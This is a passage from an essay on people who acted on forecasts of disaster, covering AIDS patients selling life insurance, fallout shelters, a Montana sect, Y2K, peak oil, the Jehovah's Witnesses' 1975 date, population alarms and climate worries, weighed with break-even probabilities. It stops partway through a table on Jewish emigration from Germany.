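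The investor would make about 15% if the man died after nine months, but the same profit would amount to less than 3% a year if he lived for five years. The man would keep the money either way. Unlike nearly every other way of acting on such a forecast, selling a policy leaves the buyer with much of the loss if the forecast is wrong. The seller gives up money that would have gone to family or friends, which matters a great deal to someone with small children and less to someone with no dependents.

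The trade grew from about $5 million in 1989 to about $400 million in 1995, according to *Selling Short Viatical Settlements*. *Viatical and Life Settlement Securitization* (2010), a law journal article, recounts how it crashed when the new drugs extended patients' lives and investors had to wait far longer for their money. The investors had read medical reports and staked their own money on the same forecast as the patients. Their losses are good evidence that few people in the early 1990s foresaw the change.

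Patients may still have misjudged the price. Bhattacharya, Goldman and Sood (2003), in *Market Evidence of Misperceived Prices and Mistaken Mortality Risks*, studied sales of life insurance by people with HIV. If buyers need a return of 15% a year, a fair price is 95% of the policy's value for a seller with six months to live and 79% for a seller with two years. The first offer looks far more generous, though both cost the seller 15% a year. The economists compared people who owned assets such as a house, and so could have borrowed money, with people who did not. If sellers were mistaken, owners should have been more likely than non-owners to sell their insurance among sicker patients, and less likely among healthier ones. If sellers were well informed, owners should have been more likely to sell in both groups. The sales fitted the first prediction better.

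It is unclear what mistake the sellers made. They may have looked only at the discount, or the sickest may have overestimated how long they would live, which would make a high price now look like a good deal. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite other evidence that people with little time left are too optimistic about their survival. In one large American survey, women aged 85 to 89 gave themselves a 30% chance of reaching 100, when the true figure was about 7%. Women in their early seventies were slightly too pessimistic, giving themselves a 51% chance of reaching 85, when the true figure was 58%. If AIDS patients resembled other very sick people, they did not generally expect to die sooner than was likely.

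### Alive and in debt

The Los Angeles Times' *New Complications for AIDS Patients* described two of the survivors in 1997. A woman it called Linda, from Laguna Beach, California, had severe pneumonia in early 1995 and expected to die within two years. After making sure she qualified for long-term disability payments, she cashed in her life insurance, charged as much as she could to her credit cards, ate out often and gave money away. Two years later her health was steady, she had married, and she had gone bankrupt. She said she would have done many things differently if she had known the drugs were coming.

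The disability payments Linda had secured were a hedge that gave her an income when she survived. Her debts weakened that protection, because borrowing can leave a person owing more than they will ever earn, while spending the last of their savings can at worst leave them with nothing. Bankruptcy limited her loss and passed part of it to the card companies.

Greg Sexton, also from Laguna Beach, went into hospital in March 1996 and was told he had a 10% chance of surviving the month. He sold everything he owned and put all his assets in a trust for his two young children. He survived, started taking the new drugs in August, and at 37 was getting by on $844 a month in disability benefits. With a 90% chance of dying within weeks, it made sense for him to provide for his children at once. But a lawyer had also helped him write a will, which would have left his property to them if he died and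 let him keep it if he lived. The trust may have protected the money from creditors, but otherwise it gave the children little that a will would not have, and it left him much poorer when he survived.

AIDS bankruptcy cases doubled between 1994 and 1997 at a free legal clinic in Orange County that helped both of them. Reckless spending explains only some of the increase. Medicine could cost $1,500 a month, patients had often been too ill to work, and employers were reluctant to hire someone with AIDS or with an unexplained gap of several years. Many of these people would have been poor in 1997 even if they had spent carefully. Older people with HIV in Ontario, interviewed for *We can hardly even do it nowadays*, also linked their lasting money troubles to early illness and loss.

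Survivorship bias also makes the spending look worse than it was. Only people who survived could go bankrupt in 1997 or tell a researcher that they regretted emptying their savings. Many others who spent their money in 1988 or 1992 died as they had expected, after a trip or a few comfortable months they would otherwise have missed. A fair assessment has to include them, and they were probably the large majority of the spenders who already had AIDS before 1990.

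The survivors have lived with the consequences for decades. Nearly half of Americans with HIV are 50 or older, according to *A cure might help, but it won't erase it all*. A 51-year-old man interviewed for *Mobile Technology for Healthy Aging Among Older HIV-Positive Black Men* said he had stayed angry with a doctor who told him he would not live to be 30. He had spent retirement money and never finished school. Another participant, aged 57, said he still did not like to think too far ahead.

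## Building shelters and moving to the country

People who expect a disaster they could survive have a reason to spend money on surviving it. This is much like buying insurance, because the buyer pays a premium now and gains only if the disaster comes. But a fire insurer pays after nearly every fire, while a cellar full of food may turn out to be too small or in the wrong place. Let C be the premium, L the loss that the preparation could prevent, p the chance of the disaster, and w the chance that the preparation works if the disaster comes. Preparing is worthwhile when pwL is greater than C, or

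p > C/(wL).

This is the break-even probability again, with a separate allowance for preparations that fail.

### Family fallout shelters

On July 25, 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, President Kennedy told Americans on television that families who escaped the blast and fire of a nuclear attack could still be saved if they had shelter. Worried callers jammed the phone lines of local civil defense offices, according to *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019), a history of the shelter trade. A few households had already built shelters. In 1955 the Anderson family of Fort Wayne, Indiana, put a steel bunker 15 feet under their front yard, according to Air & Space's *Dig Into the Nuclear Era's Homegrown Fallout Shelters*.

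Shelter prices in 1961 ranged from $150 to tens of thousands of dollars. A steel kit from Kelsey Hayes, a maker of wheels and brakes, cost $725. An Orlando firm sold finished shelters for $2,195, more than a third of what a typical family earned in a year. The Federal Housing Administration let families refinance their homes to pay for shelters costing up to $10,000.

Far more people looked at shelters than bought them. James Cline, who managed a lumber company in Royal Oak, Michigan, displayed a Kelsey Hayes model that more than 2,000 people walked through in eight weeks, but he sold only one. *Consumer Reports* put total sales at 200,000 kits in 1961 and 1962, roughly one for every 270 American households. The true number of shelters was probably higher, since some owners hid theirs from the neighbors and others hired builders. In a survey in Northampton, Massachusetts, many people were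 eager to protect themselves, but only one person surveyed had built a shelter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A house for Dr. Strangelove*.

Buyers had good reason to distrust the shelters they were offered. In Las Vegas, a swimming-pool company renamed itself the Fox Hole Shelter Company and turned an old pool design upside down. A customer in Philadelphia noticed halfway through construction that his shelter had no ventilation. Arthur Doolittle, of Long Island, answered an advertisement for a $495 shelter. A salesman who claimed to speak for the government told him he lived too close to New York City for that model and sold him a better one for $1,250. Doolittle took out a federally backed loan. The company put a frame in his cellar, promised to come back and correct it, and then disconnected its telephone.

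Honest dealers lost money too. James Byrne, a Detroit plywood salesman, spent $20,000 on advertising after Kelsey Hayes assured him that two men could put up a shelter in two to four hours. His workers took ten hours and needed about ten more to fill the walls with sand. Byrne's door-to-door team sold nothing. He cut the price by $100 during the Cuban missile crisis, still found no buyers, and eventually gave his display model away. By the start of 1963, some 600 shelter companies had filed for bankruptcy. Their owners had also acted on a forecast, that demand for shelters would last, and many lost more than a typical buyer did.

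### What a shelter could have saved

A fallout shelter offers little protection from a nearby explosion, but it shields people from radioactive dust, which loses most of its radioactivity within two weeks. American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* describes a five-megaton bomb exploding in Times Square, which would destroy almost everything within two miles. Several miles out, fallout would be the main danger, and a household with a concrete shelter and two weeks of provisions might well survive. A shelter's value therefore depended mostly on its location. It could save families who lived far enough from a target to escape the blast but close enough, and downwind, to receive heavy fallout.

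Whether a shelter is worth buying can depend more on its chance of working than on its price. Suppose a family values its lives at $1 million in 1961 dollars and thinks a $2,195 shelter has a 20% chance of saving it if war comes. The shelter is worth buying if the family thinks the probability of war during the shelter's life is above 2,195/(0.2 × 1,000,000), or about 1.1%. If the family thinks the shelter has only a 1% chance of saving it, that threshold rises to about 22%.

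Someone could expect a nuclear war and still sensibly refuse to build a shelter. According to Design Observer, polls showed that Americans rejected shelters because they did not believe the shelters would protect them. One respondent saw no point in doing anything if a bomb would blow everyone up.

That view was probably too gloomy in 1961. The Soviet Union had bombers and a handful of long-range missiles, as Ellsberg learned that September, and could have destroyed only a limited number of American cities. A small-town family with a sound shelter had a fair chance of needing it and being saved by it. But the public did not know how small the Soviet force was, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than a thousand missiles. Survivors would also have come out to a country short of food and doctors, which makes survival worth less than the calculation assumes.

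### Keeping the neighbors out

A shelter stocked for four people may not keep ten alive, so owners had to decide what to do if neighbors asked to come in. In August 1961 *Time* magazine quoted a man from a Chicago suburb who planned to mount a machine gun at his shelter's hatch. The next month the Jesuit priest L. C. McHugh argued that a father could rightly use force against people trying to break into his family's shelter. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, condemned saving oneself without regard for the neighbors. According to CBS News' *Almanac*, a television episode of *The Twilight Zone* that autumn showed neighbors turning against each other after a false alarm. Kenneth Rose's history of the shelter craze, *One Nation Underground* (2001), treats this quarrel as one reason the public turned against family shelters.

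A shelter owner who relied on a gun had to pay for it, and was still less likely to survive than someone whose neighbors had their own shelters. In November 1961, Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, told him that the question of ownership had "turned ugly", and the administration shifted its support to public shelters.

Switzerland largely avoided the problem by aiming to give everyone a place. A 1963 law generally required owners of new buildings to include a shelter or pay toward a public one, and the country now has enough places for its whole population of about nine million. In 2006 the Swiss spent around 167 million francs on shelters, or about 22 francs per resident. A reinforced room is much cheaper to add while builders are digging a basement than afterwards. Swiss shelters were also more likely to work than many American ones, because they are good at stopping fallout,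 and the main danger to neutral Switzerland was fallout from attacks on its neighbors. No nuclear attack has come, and many households use their shelter as a storeroom or wine cellar.

### Montana, March 1990

Unlike most American families who bought shelters in 1961, many members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, a religious group that owned a large ranch beside Yellowstone National Park, gave up their homes and jobs. Their leader, Elizabeth Clare Prophet, passed on what she said were messages from "Ascended Masters", including Jesus. From late 1986 she warned that a Soviet nuclear attack was increasingly likely, and in late 1989 she declared March and April 1990 a danger period.

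The Los Angeles Times' *Sect Orders Members Into Bomb Shelters* (1990) reports that nearly 2,000 members from around the country joined about 2,000 who already lived in the area. The church's main shelter was designed for 756 people, and members owned about 44 others, each for 6 to 125 people. CDAMM's *Church Universal and Triumphant and The Summit Lighthouse*, by Prophet's daughter Erin, says church leaders warned anyone without a shelter to leave the state. Some members sold their homes, quit their jobs and charged their credit cards to the limit to pay for the shelters, according to High Country News (1999).

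The church also expected trouble from outsiders. Police had arrested a staff member in 1989 for buying military-style rifles under a false identity, and Prophet's husband later went to prison for his part in the purchase. Children faced the prospect of seven months to seven years underground. At least five teenagers left home, including 16-year-old Chris Gilbert, who was living in a foster home when the Los Angeles Times interviewed him for *A Test of Faith* (1990).

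On the night of March 15, thousands of members went into the shelters for what the church called a drill. When they came out the next morning, there were cars on the highway and jets overhead. Most went straight back to work, unlike the Pentecostals of the early 1960s, who had stayed underground for six weeks.

Suppliers then demanded payment for dried beans, plywood and cement, and contractors put legal claims on the shelters. Fuel tanks at the main shelter cracked and leaked about 31,000 gallons, which cost nearly $1 million to clean up. The church lost about a third of its members. How many households went bankrupt or lost their savings is unknown, but few probably had much money in reserve. In a 1993 survey of 300 people at a church conference, only 12% earned more than $50,000 a year.

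Prophet's forecast was poor, since she dismissed the fall of the Berlin Wall as a trick. Montana was also an odd refuge from a Soviet first strike, because its nuclear missile silos, about 200 of them, would have been important targets. Members had paid to move closer to them, although prevailing winds would probably have carried most of the fallout away from the valley.

Many who stayed in the church concluded that their prayers had prevented the war. Prophet had always said that prayer might do so, and nobody can test whether it did. Ten years later, computer programmers also said that their work had prevented a disaster, which is easier to test.

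### Preparing for the year 2000

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might mistake 2000 for 1900. Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history* describes how a British store's computer rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because it read the use-by date of 01/00 as January 1900. By the late 1990s some experts feared that the "Y2K" problem would stop banks, telephones and power plants. They worried about both ordinary software and embedded systems, the chips that control machinery.

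Most household preparations were cheap. A contributor to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, already kept two weeks of food and emergency power at his rural home. For Y2K he planned to fill the refrigerator, top off the car and perhaps double his cash and water. The teacher of a preparedness class described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Remember Y2K?* called stored food "an edible mistake". In a survey cited in Cleveland Scene's *Y2K Why Not*, 10% of technology executives planned to stockpile canned goods, 11% to buy generators and woodstoves, and 13% to buy alarms, fencing and firearms.

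By her reasoning, a household that would eat $150 worth of a $200 food store anyway risks only $50. If the store would be worth $20,000 in a disaster, this lowers the break-even probability of a disaster from about 1% to about 0.25%. Fencing and a generator are harder to use up, though a generator may be useful in a storm.

Others moved to farms. Salon's *Millennium bugging out* (1998) describes how Paul Milne, a former commodities broker, took his family to a 10-acre farm in Virginia, where they raised livestock, fitted hand pumps to the wells and stockpiled guns. Robert Andrews, a former pastor from Lynnwood, Washington, moved with his church group to a survival farm near Colville, according to Seattle Weekly.

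The best-qualified of these movers was Ed Yourdon, a respected writer on software engineering. Around the start of 1998 he left New York City for rural New Mexico. The computer scientist Peter Norvig quotes him as writing in March 1998 that New York and a dozen other cities would resemble Beirut in January 2000, and that the US government would fail. *Ed Yourdon's "Sayonara" Gives Me Pause* (Atlee, 1999) reproduces the essay with which he withdrew from the public debate in mid-1999. In it he still expected a bad outcome, and promised to apologize if he was wrong. He argued that a last burst of effort could not save the situation, because thirty years of records showed that a quarter of software projects were cancelled and that others ran late.

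The lights were on in Taos on the morning of January 1, 2000. Yourdon (2000), in *Ed Yourdon's Jan 1, 2000 Assessment of Y2K*, wrote that he had "no regrets or apologies" for his preparations. He compared them to the car, health and fire insurance he had bought the year before and not needed. He was keeping the tuna and rice because winter storms sometimes cut off the power. Six months later, in *Year 2000 Postmortem*, he thought it "safe to declare victory" over the bug. But his fellow consultant Don Estes (2000) asked "How did we get it so wrong?" in *What Have We Learned from Year 2000?*

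Yourdon's comparison to fire insurance fits the food much better than the move. Fire insurance costs a small fraction of what a house is worth, and the owner can keep living there. Yourdon could write and consult from New Mexico, and his later online profile lists New York City as his home, so his move was fairly reversible. An office worker who quit to leave the city would have had more trouble going back.

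### Warnings that lead to a remedy

When people act on a warning and remove the danger, the warning looks false afterwards. Suppose a computer problem, if real, has a 50% chance of causing a disaster without repairs and a 1% chance with them, and an observer thinks the problem is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If nobody repairs anything and nothing happens, the observer should lower the chance that the problem was real from 50% to 33%. If everyone makes repairs and nothing happens, the observer should lower it only to 49.7%, because a calm New Year was almost certain whether or not the problem was real.

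Many people nevertheless took the calm as proof of a hoax. American RadioWorks' *Why Look At Y2K?* found that nearly all reporting after January 1 focused on how everyone had been duped. Thomas (2017), who had led Y2K work for the consulting firm Deloitte, recalled a growing feeling that greedy consultants had invented the problem.

To learn whether the repairs mattered, we need evidence from places that made few of them. Meadows (2000), an environmental scientist, argued that the repair explanation lost all credibility when midnight passed in Asia and Russia without disaster. This objection is strong but has weaknesses. Yourdon pointed out that Russia had switched its electric system to manual control for the night, and that many banks, pipelines and refineries elsewhere had shut systems down or run them by hand. Poorer countries also depended less on computers and could use corrected software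 that companies elsewhere had already paid for.

Outside checkers typically found between 100 and 1,000 remaining date errors in every million lines of repaired code, and rated 30% to 40% of them moderate or serious. The fault was real and widespread. But if that many errors survived and caused so little trouble, most of the errors that programmers removed probably would not have caused a catastrophe either. Some of the surviving errors did cause failures on the day. TIME's *Y2K came and went* reports that computers at a Japanese nuclear plant reset their dates to 2036 and stopped displaying some information about the control rods. Engineers soon fixed the problem.

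Embedded systems seem to have been the most exaggerated part of the danger. In *On This Day Pre-Y2K* (2000), a collection of old forum posts, one disappointed believer asked how many chemical plants had to find no problems before someone called off the alarm. He blamed the research company Gartner Group, the US Senate and several governments rather than the fringe prophets, because he had always known the prophets were "over the top".

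Y2K repairs probably prevented a great many billing, payroll and banking errors, but the long blackouts and riots that households feared were never very likely. The United States spent $50 billion to $100 billion on the repairs. In *Looking back at Y2K from the Trump era*, Cringely (2020) thinks companies would have spent about half of that on better computers anyway.

In 1999, a household deciding how to prepare had to consider the risk that would remain after the repairs. Official warnings made it reasonable to believe in a small risk, which was enough to justify buying food. Leaving the city made sense only to someone who thought the repairs would largely fail. Yourdon did think this, so his forecast can't be defended by pointing out that the repairs succeeded. A programmer who said in 1995 that systems would break if they weren't repaired could be right even though they never broke.

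### Peak oil

Peak oil is the theory that world oil output will reach a maximum and then decline. Between 2005 and 2010, more than 200,000 Americans came to believe that oil scarcity would soon bring down industrial society, according to Schneider-Mayerson (2013), in *National Decline as the End of the World*. Hemenway (2010), in *Apocalypse, Not*, accepted the geology without expecting collapse, and was suspicious of fellow believers in peak oil who had borrowed their slogans from Y2K.

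Schneider-Mayerson surveyed believers about how they had prepared. Resilience's *Peak Oil* (2017), a review of the resulting book, gives these figures:

| Change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stockpiled goods | nearly 75% |
| Drove less | 53% |
| Bought a more fuel-efficient car | 32% |
| Changed occupation | one in five |
| Did nothing to prepare | 11% |

Others bought land or precious metals. The respondents were self-selected readers of two popular blogs, so they had probably changed their lives more than the average believer. Another survey, of 2,005 people on two sustainability mailing lists in late 2009, covered concern about climate change as well as oil. GOOD observed that the hard or expensive changes were at the bottom of its list.

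The most common responses would have done little harm even if no shortage came. Driving less, for example, saves money at any oil price. Changing occupation is a much larger commitment, but the figures do not show how many people took a pay cut or later returned to their old work. Friends and relatives called some believers "kooks" and "crackpots", and many believers stopped mentioning their views.

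Richard Heinberg wrote in *Peak Everything* in 2010 that world oil production was at or very near its peak. Output instead rose from about 74 million barrels a day in 2005 to about 82 million in 2019. American production more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, as companies learned to extract oil from shale by fracturing the rock. The believers were partly right, because production from conventional wells has grown little since the mid-2000s, but oil at $100 a barrel made shale worth drilling. Like Yourdon in 1999, they had correctly identified a problem and then assumed that nobody could deal with it in time.

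By about 2011 the movement was fading. Resilience's *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* later described it as dead for all practical purposes.

### Those who wanted to live in the country anyway

A move is easier to justify if the family would enjoy the new life without a disaster. Suppose that moving to a farm costs $60,000 in lost pay and expenses, and would leave the family $100,000 better off in a collapse. The move breaks even if the probability of a collapse is 60,000/160,000, or about 38%. If the family also thinks that living in the country is worth $50,000, the net cost when no collapse comes is only $10,000, and the break-even probability falls to about 9%. Voice Media Group's *Bugged By the Millennium* describes a couple who planned a hidden house because of Y2K but had already hoped to live somewhere remote one day, so they were mostly bringing forward a move they wanted.

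Perhaps a million North Americans made a similar move during the 1970s in the back-to-the-land movement. Some expected industrial society to break down, and the oil shortages seemed to support them, but many just wanted to grow food and live more simply. Many gave up within a few years because of poverty, isolation or failing marriages. Those who stayed often depended on a paid job nearby. Their satisfaction did not depend on whether society collapsed, so there was no predicted date whose passing could disappoint them.

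In Montana, the church's new president abandoned the plan for a self-sufficient community because members were poor farmers in the high desert and buying food was cheaper. Some members settled in well, and Edward Francis, Prophet's former husband, said in 1999 that they had come to prefer much about rural life. Malkolm and Jennifer Kenley had sold a thriving business in England to join the spiritual community that the church had promised. They threatened to sue when the church opened their subdivision to outside buyers in 1998, and a year later they had left.

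## Putting off children, education and careers

The Kenleys gave up a good business to move to Montana, but they could start another one. Other decisions based on a forecast of transformation take years that people cannot get back. A woman who delays having children from age 34 to 43 because she expects the world to end will often be unable to have them.

Delay differs from refusal because it can be reversed. Someone who puts off having a child at 25 can still decide to have one, but the longer they wait, the closer the delay comes to a refusal.

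### What waiting costs

In *Can assisted reproduction technology compensate for the natural decline in fertility with age?*, the demographer Henri Leridon (2004) estimated that 91% of women who start trying at 30 conceive a child within four years and carry it to birth, compared with 84% of those who start at 35 and 64% of those who start at 40. Fertility treatment makes up for only about half of the births lost by waiting from 30 to 35, and for fewer than a third of those lost by waiting from 35 to 40.

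Suppose a couple think having a child just before a disaster would be as bad as having one in normal times would be good, and expect to know within five years whether the disaster is coming. If the woman is 30, waiting lowers their chance of having a child by 7 percentage points if the forecast is wrong, and avoids a 91% chance of having a child born into the disaster if it is right. Waiting is therefore the better choice if they think the probability of disaster is above 7/(91 + 7), or about 7%. If she is 35, the threshold is 20/(84 + 20), or about 19%. If she chooses sterilization at 30 instead of waiting, they lose the whole 91% chance even if the forecast is wrong, so the threshold rises to 50%.

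A fairly small risk can therefore justify a few years' delay for a couple in their twenties, though couples who want several children run out of time sooner. The calculation also depends on the couple finding out, while they wait, whether the forecast was right. If the forecast has no date, they may know no more at 35 than they did at 30, and waiting another five years will reduce their chances of having children by nearly three times as much as the first five did.

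People can put off training for longer, but those who start late have fewer working years to benefit from it. Suppose a course of study raises a person's pay by $10,000 a year until they retire at 67. They would earn an extra $450,000 in total if they finished at 22, but $300,000 if they finished at 37. Older students also usually give up a higher wage to study, and may have children to support. Students who leave university now because of AI would face the same kind of loss if they were wrong and went back late. Early jobs matter for a similar reason, because people use them to learn the skills they need for better-paid work.

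### Jehovah's Witnesses and 1975

In 1966 the leaders of Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian movement that has set several dates for the end of the present world, published a new chronology. It dated Adam's creation to the autumn of 4026 BC, which meant that 6,000 years of human history would end in the autumn of 1975. The leaders thought it fitting for Christ's thousand-year reign to begin then and fill the seventh thousand years. In Awake! (1966), a magazine that printed nearly 4.5 million copies of each issue, they conceded that only God knew the day and hour, but said that "a brief period of years at the most" remained.

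The leadership went on mixing caution with urgency. *1975 New Info*, a collection of quotations compiled by Feuerbacher, a critic, gives examples of both. In March 1968 the leadership reminded members that only about ninety months remained of the 6,000 years. From that autumn, it told them to stop teaching anyone who had studied for six months without making a commitment, because there was no time to spend years on one student.

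The advice to young people was less cautious. JWfacts' *1975*, a page on another critical site, quotes a May 1969 article telling them they would "never grow old in this present system of things". The article said a college course would take four to eight years, and by then the system would be near its finish or already gone. In May 1974 the members' newsletter reported that some Witnesses were selling their homes to preach, and called this "a fine way to spend the short time remaining".

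That November, in Awake!'s *Is This the Time to Have Children?* (1974), the leaders compared the present with the years before the Romans destroyed Jerusalem, when parents with small children found it hard to flee. They said that many couples had decided against children "at this time", partly to be freer to preach. They also said that the Bible did not forbid parenthood and that nobody should criticize couples for either choice.

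The year ended without Armageddon. In The Watchtower's *A Solid Basis for Confidence* (1976), the leadership told disappointed members that their own understanding had been based on "wrong premises" and asked those who had counted on the date, "are you really the loser?" It did not express regret that its publications had made the date seem probable rather than merely possible until The Watchtower's *Choosing the Best Way of Life* (1980).

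### What the members gave up

Richard Singelenberg's 1989 study of Dutch Witnesses, *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that the failure hurt recruitment, according to Kelly. Worldwide, the average number of Witnesses who preached rose from 1.38 million in 1970 to 2.14 million in 1976, then fell to 2.09 million in 1978. This net fall of about 2% understates how many left, because new converts replaced some of them. Christianity Today's *Jehovah's Witnesses Are Killer Cult, Says Defector* reports that baptisms fell by a third in 1976. Losses varied by country. South Korea lost 26% of its active members between August 1975 and November 1978, while the movement's yearbook mentions only "a few" departures in Norway.

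None of these figures measures how many people reached 45 without the children or training they had wanted. The best measure of how many changed their working lives is the number of "pioneers", members who preach full-time. The United States had 20,394 pioneers in early 1974, 34% more than a year before. But the country already had 323,688 Witnesses in 1969, so pioneers were at most about 6% of the membership.

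In a 1976 article meant to correct members' behavior, the leadership asked whether families should let a house decay, or put off medical care, because they would need it for only a few more months. It had no reason to warn against this unless some members were doing it. Paul Grundy, who runs JWfacts, recalls members who cashed in their pensions, canceled their health insurance, or sold their homes and moved into caravans. Grundy is hostile to the organization and gives no numbers, but the 1976 article makes these stories easier to believe.

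The personal accounts that the movement printed are mostly success stories. In one Watchtower account, a father of four gave up a well-paid job as a crane operator in June 1967 to preach. His children went into full-time preaching without having started careers, and the youngest was about to become the family's sixth pioneer while still at school.

The leadership wrote in The Watchtower's *Responsible Childbearing in This Time of the End* (1988) that couples who had given up parenthood to serve full-time "have no regrets". Some of the couples surely meant it, since they had spent years traveling and working with people they cared about. But the couples described were still serving in the movement, and those who regretted their choice were more likely to have left.

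### The date and the distrust of college

An eighteen-year-old who skipped college in 1969 because of the 1975 date was 24 when it passed. Starting college at 24 instead of 18 would have cost that person about six years of higher pay, or $60,000 of the $450,000 in the earlier example. If that person never enrolled, the date alone cannot explain why.

The movement also distrusted higher education for reasons unrelated to any predicted date. In March 1969 the leadership told young people not to let school counselors "brainwash" them into wanting to get ahead in the world. A Watchtower story from the same year describes a student who quit college partly because of organized cheating on exams, and who had come to value Bible study more than a degree. In 2014, Pew Research Center found that 12% of American Witnesses had a bachelor's degree, compared with 27% of all adults. Most of these Witnesses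 were converts, so the gap partly reflects who joins, and many were far too young for the failed 1975 date to have influenced them. The leadership did not announce until 2025 that further education was each member's own decision.

The date probably explains much of the rush into full-time preaching in 1973 and 1974, while the long-standing distrust of college explains why many who had put it off never went. The same could happen with children. Around the Second World War, the movement's president had already advised members to put off marriage and children, according to Watchtower Documents' *The WTS and the End of the World*. In The Watchtower's *Questions From Readers* (1951), readers asked about contraception in view of the "perilous last days", and the editors left the decision to each couple.

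A woman who was 24 in 1966 and put off having children until after 1975 was 33 when the date passed, and probably still had time to have a child. A woman who was 34 in 1966 was already 43, and probably had little time left. Even the younger woman had no clear signal to stop waiting, because the leadership had withdrawn the date but still taught that the end was very near.

### The population alarm

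Witness leaders also borrowed from secular forecasters. They quoted *Famine 1975!* (1967), in which William and Paul Paddock predicted that the greatest famines in history would strike poor countries by 1975. The 1974 article on children cited a newspaper report that some experts expected as many as a billion people to starve by early 1975. A Witness couple who read it could have decided not to have children because they expected famine, as an atheist environmentalist might have.

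The most influential of these forecasts was *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programs governments began. Later printings changed the period to the 1970s and 1980s. In Meridian Magazine's *When Strangers Told Me My Family Was Too Big*, a mother who was expecting her third child when the book came out recalls its opening: "The battle to feed all of humanity is over."

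Stephanie Mills, the valedictorian at Mills College in California, had been influenced by the book. On June 1, 1969, she gave a graduation speech called "The Future Is a Cruel Hoax". *Commencement, 1969* quotes her as saying that the most humane thing she could do was "to have no children at all". She called herself "an ex-potential parent". According to All Our Yesterdays' *June 1, 1969*, she also said that humanity was "breeding ourselves out of existence".

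People refused to have children because they expected the child to suffer or to add to everyone else's suffering. The first reason was weak for an American in 1969, even if Ehrlich was right, because he expected most of the starvation in poorer countries. The second applied even if the parents were not in danger, but one couple's decision could do very little to prevent a famine. Mills's speech may have had more effect than her childlessness, since it reached other people who were deciding whether to have children.

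Famines killed several million people in the 1970s and 1980s, according to compilations of famine deaths, not the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had predicted. The world death rate fell, although he had written that nothing could prevent a substantial rise. Fertility also fell quickly, from about five children per woman worldwide in the late 1960s to fewer than three by 2000. A speaker at the first Earth Day, in 1970, had warned that the world's population might double in thirty years. In *Earth Day 2017* (2017), the same speaker notes that it reached "only" 6.1 billion in 2000 because the birth rate had dropped faster than expected.

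Ehrlich and his wife Anne defended the book in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009). They estimated that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and hunger-related diseases since 1968, and argued that the book had, if anything, been too optimistic about the environment. They admitted that the famines had been smaller than they predicted, mainly because new crop varieties and farming methods raised harvests faster than most experts expected.

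The figure of 300 million counts deaths over forty years among people whom long-term malnutrition had made vulnerable to disease. That is a terrible number, but the book had predicted mass famine within a decade or two and a rising death rate. Unlike the Y2K repairs, Ehrlich's warning doesn't deserve much of the credit for preventing the predicted disaster. Population still grew by about two-thirds between 1970 and 2000, and larger harvests fed the extra people. Governments also used scenarios like Ehrlich's to justify forcibly sterilizing people who had not chosen to act on anyone's forecast.

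### People who chose sterilization

Some people who feared overpopulation had themselves sterilized. Ehrlich had a vasectomy after the birth of his only child, and Zero Population Growth, which he helped found in 1968, encouraged others to limit their families. There is little systematic evidence on people who were sterilized young for this reason.

The nearest substitute is a large American study of women who chose sterilization for all kinds of reasons between 1978 and 1987. *Poststerilization Regret* (Hillis et al., 1999) estimated that 20% of those aged 30 or younger when sterilized would express regret within 14 years, compared with 6% of older women. Among women who had never had a child, however, the estimate was only about 6%. Doctors often refused to sterilize young women without children, so those who succeeded had probably thought hard about it and were unusually determined. A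 22-year-old who chose sterilization during a year of alarming news might have been less certain.

Mills does not appear to have regretted her choice. Inside Higher Ed reports that forty years after the speech she had no children, was still an environmental activist, and had returned to the college in 2009 to speak again. She still asked young people to examine their conscience and their "true desires" before having children. A person who mainly wanted a life of activism lost little by renouncing children, whether or not the famine came. But Mills was publicly known for her vow, which would have made any regret harder to admit.

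### Climate change and births

In a 2021 survey by Hickman and colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children. Most were at an age when few people in rich countries have children anyway, so their answers are weak evidence of how many births climate change will prevent.

The wording of the question also makes a large difference. In 2021 Pew Research Center asked childless Americans under 50 why they were unlikely to have children. More than half said they did not want any. Of those who had another reason, 5% named the environment in their own words. In 2023 Pew gave a similar group a list of possible reasons, and 26% said the environment was a major one. Many people probably share the worry, but few would name it first.

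*Are Environmental Concerns Deterring People from Having Children?* (Lockwood, Powdthavee and Oswald, 2022) uses British survey data that followed people over time. People with no interest in living in an environmentally friendly way were considerably more likely to have a child in the following years than committed environmentalists. The difference remained after the economists allowed for age, education and several other characteristics. Tracking births gives better evidence of whether the worry prevents them than asking people about their intentions, but people who care a great deal about the environment may also want fewer children for other reasons. The study also cannot distinguish delayed births from births that will never happen.

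Schneider-Mayerson and Leong (2020) surveyed 607 Americans aged 27 to 45 who already took climate change into account when thinking about having children. Nearly all were very worried about the life their children would have, and about 60% were very worried about the carbon emissions another person would cause. About 6% of the parents regretted having had children. People can regret either choice, but someone who has decided against children at 30 can still change their mind, while a parent cannot undo the decision.

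People worried about climate change have better scientific grounds for concern than readers of *Famine 1975!* did, but those grounds don't settle whether to have a child. Climate scientists expect damage to grow over many decades, so there is no date after which a couple will know whether they were right to wait. A couple who want a child but wait for the outlook to become clear will probably still be waiting at 40. A couple who never much wanted children lose nothing by deciding at 30 not to have them, and they don't need the forecast to justify that choice.

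## Leaving in time

Jews who left Germany in 1933 learned within ten years that they had been right to go, whereas couples who put off having children because of climate change may never learn whether they were right.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who taught in Berlin, kept two packed suitcases in his room after Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. He later recalled taking a nearly empty train to Vienna around the end of March. The next day the same train was overcrowded, and guards stopped it at the border and questioned the passengers. Szilard concluded that a person need not be much cleverer than other people, only a day earlier. He was 35 and single and could do physics in almost any country, so he had much less to lose by leaving than a married lawyer who knew only German law.

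### How many left

In January 1933 about 523,000 Jews lived in Germany, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Jewish Refugees, 1933–1939*. Emigration was legal until October 1941, and most people who left did so in the first year or the last two before the war, or in a slow stream between:

| Period | Jews who left Germany |
|---|---|
| 1933 | 37,000–38,000 |
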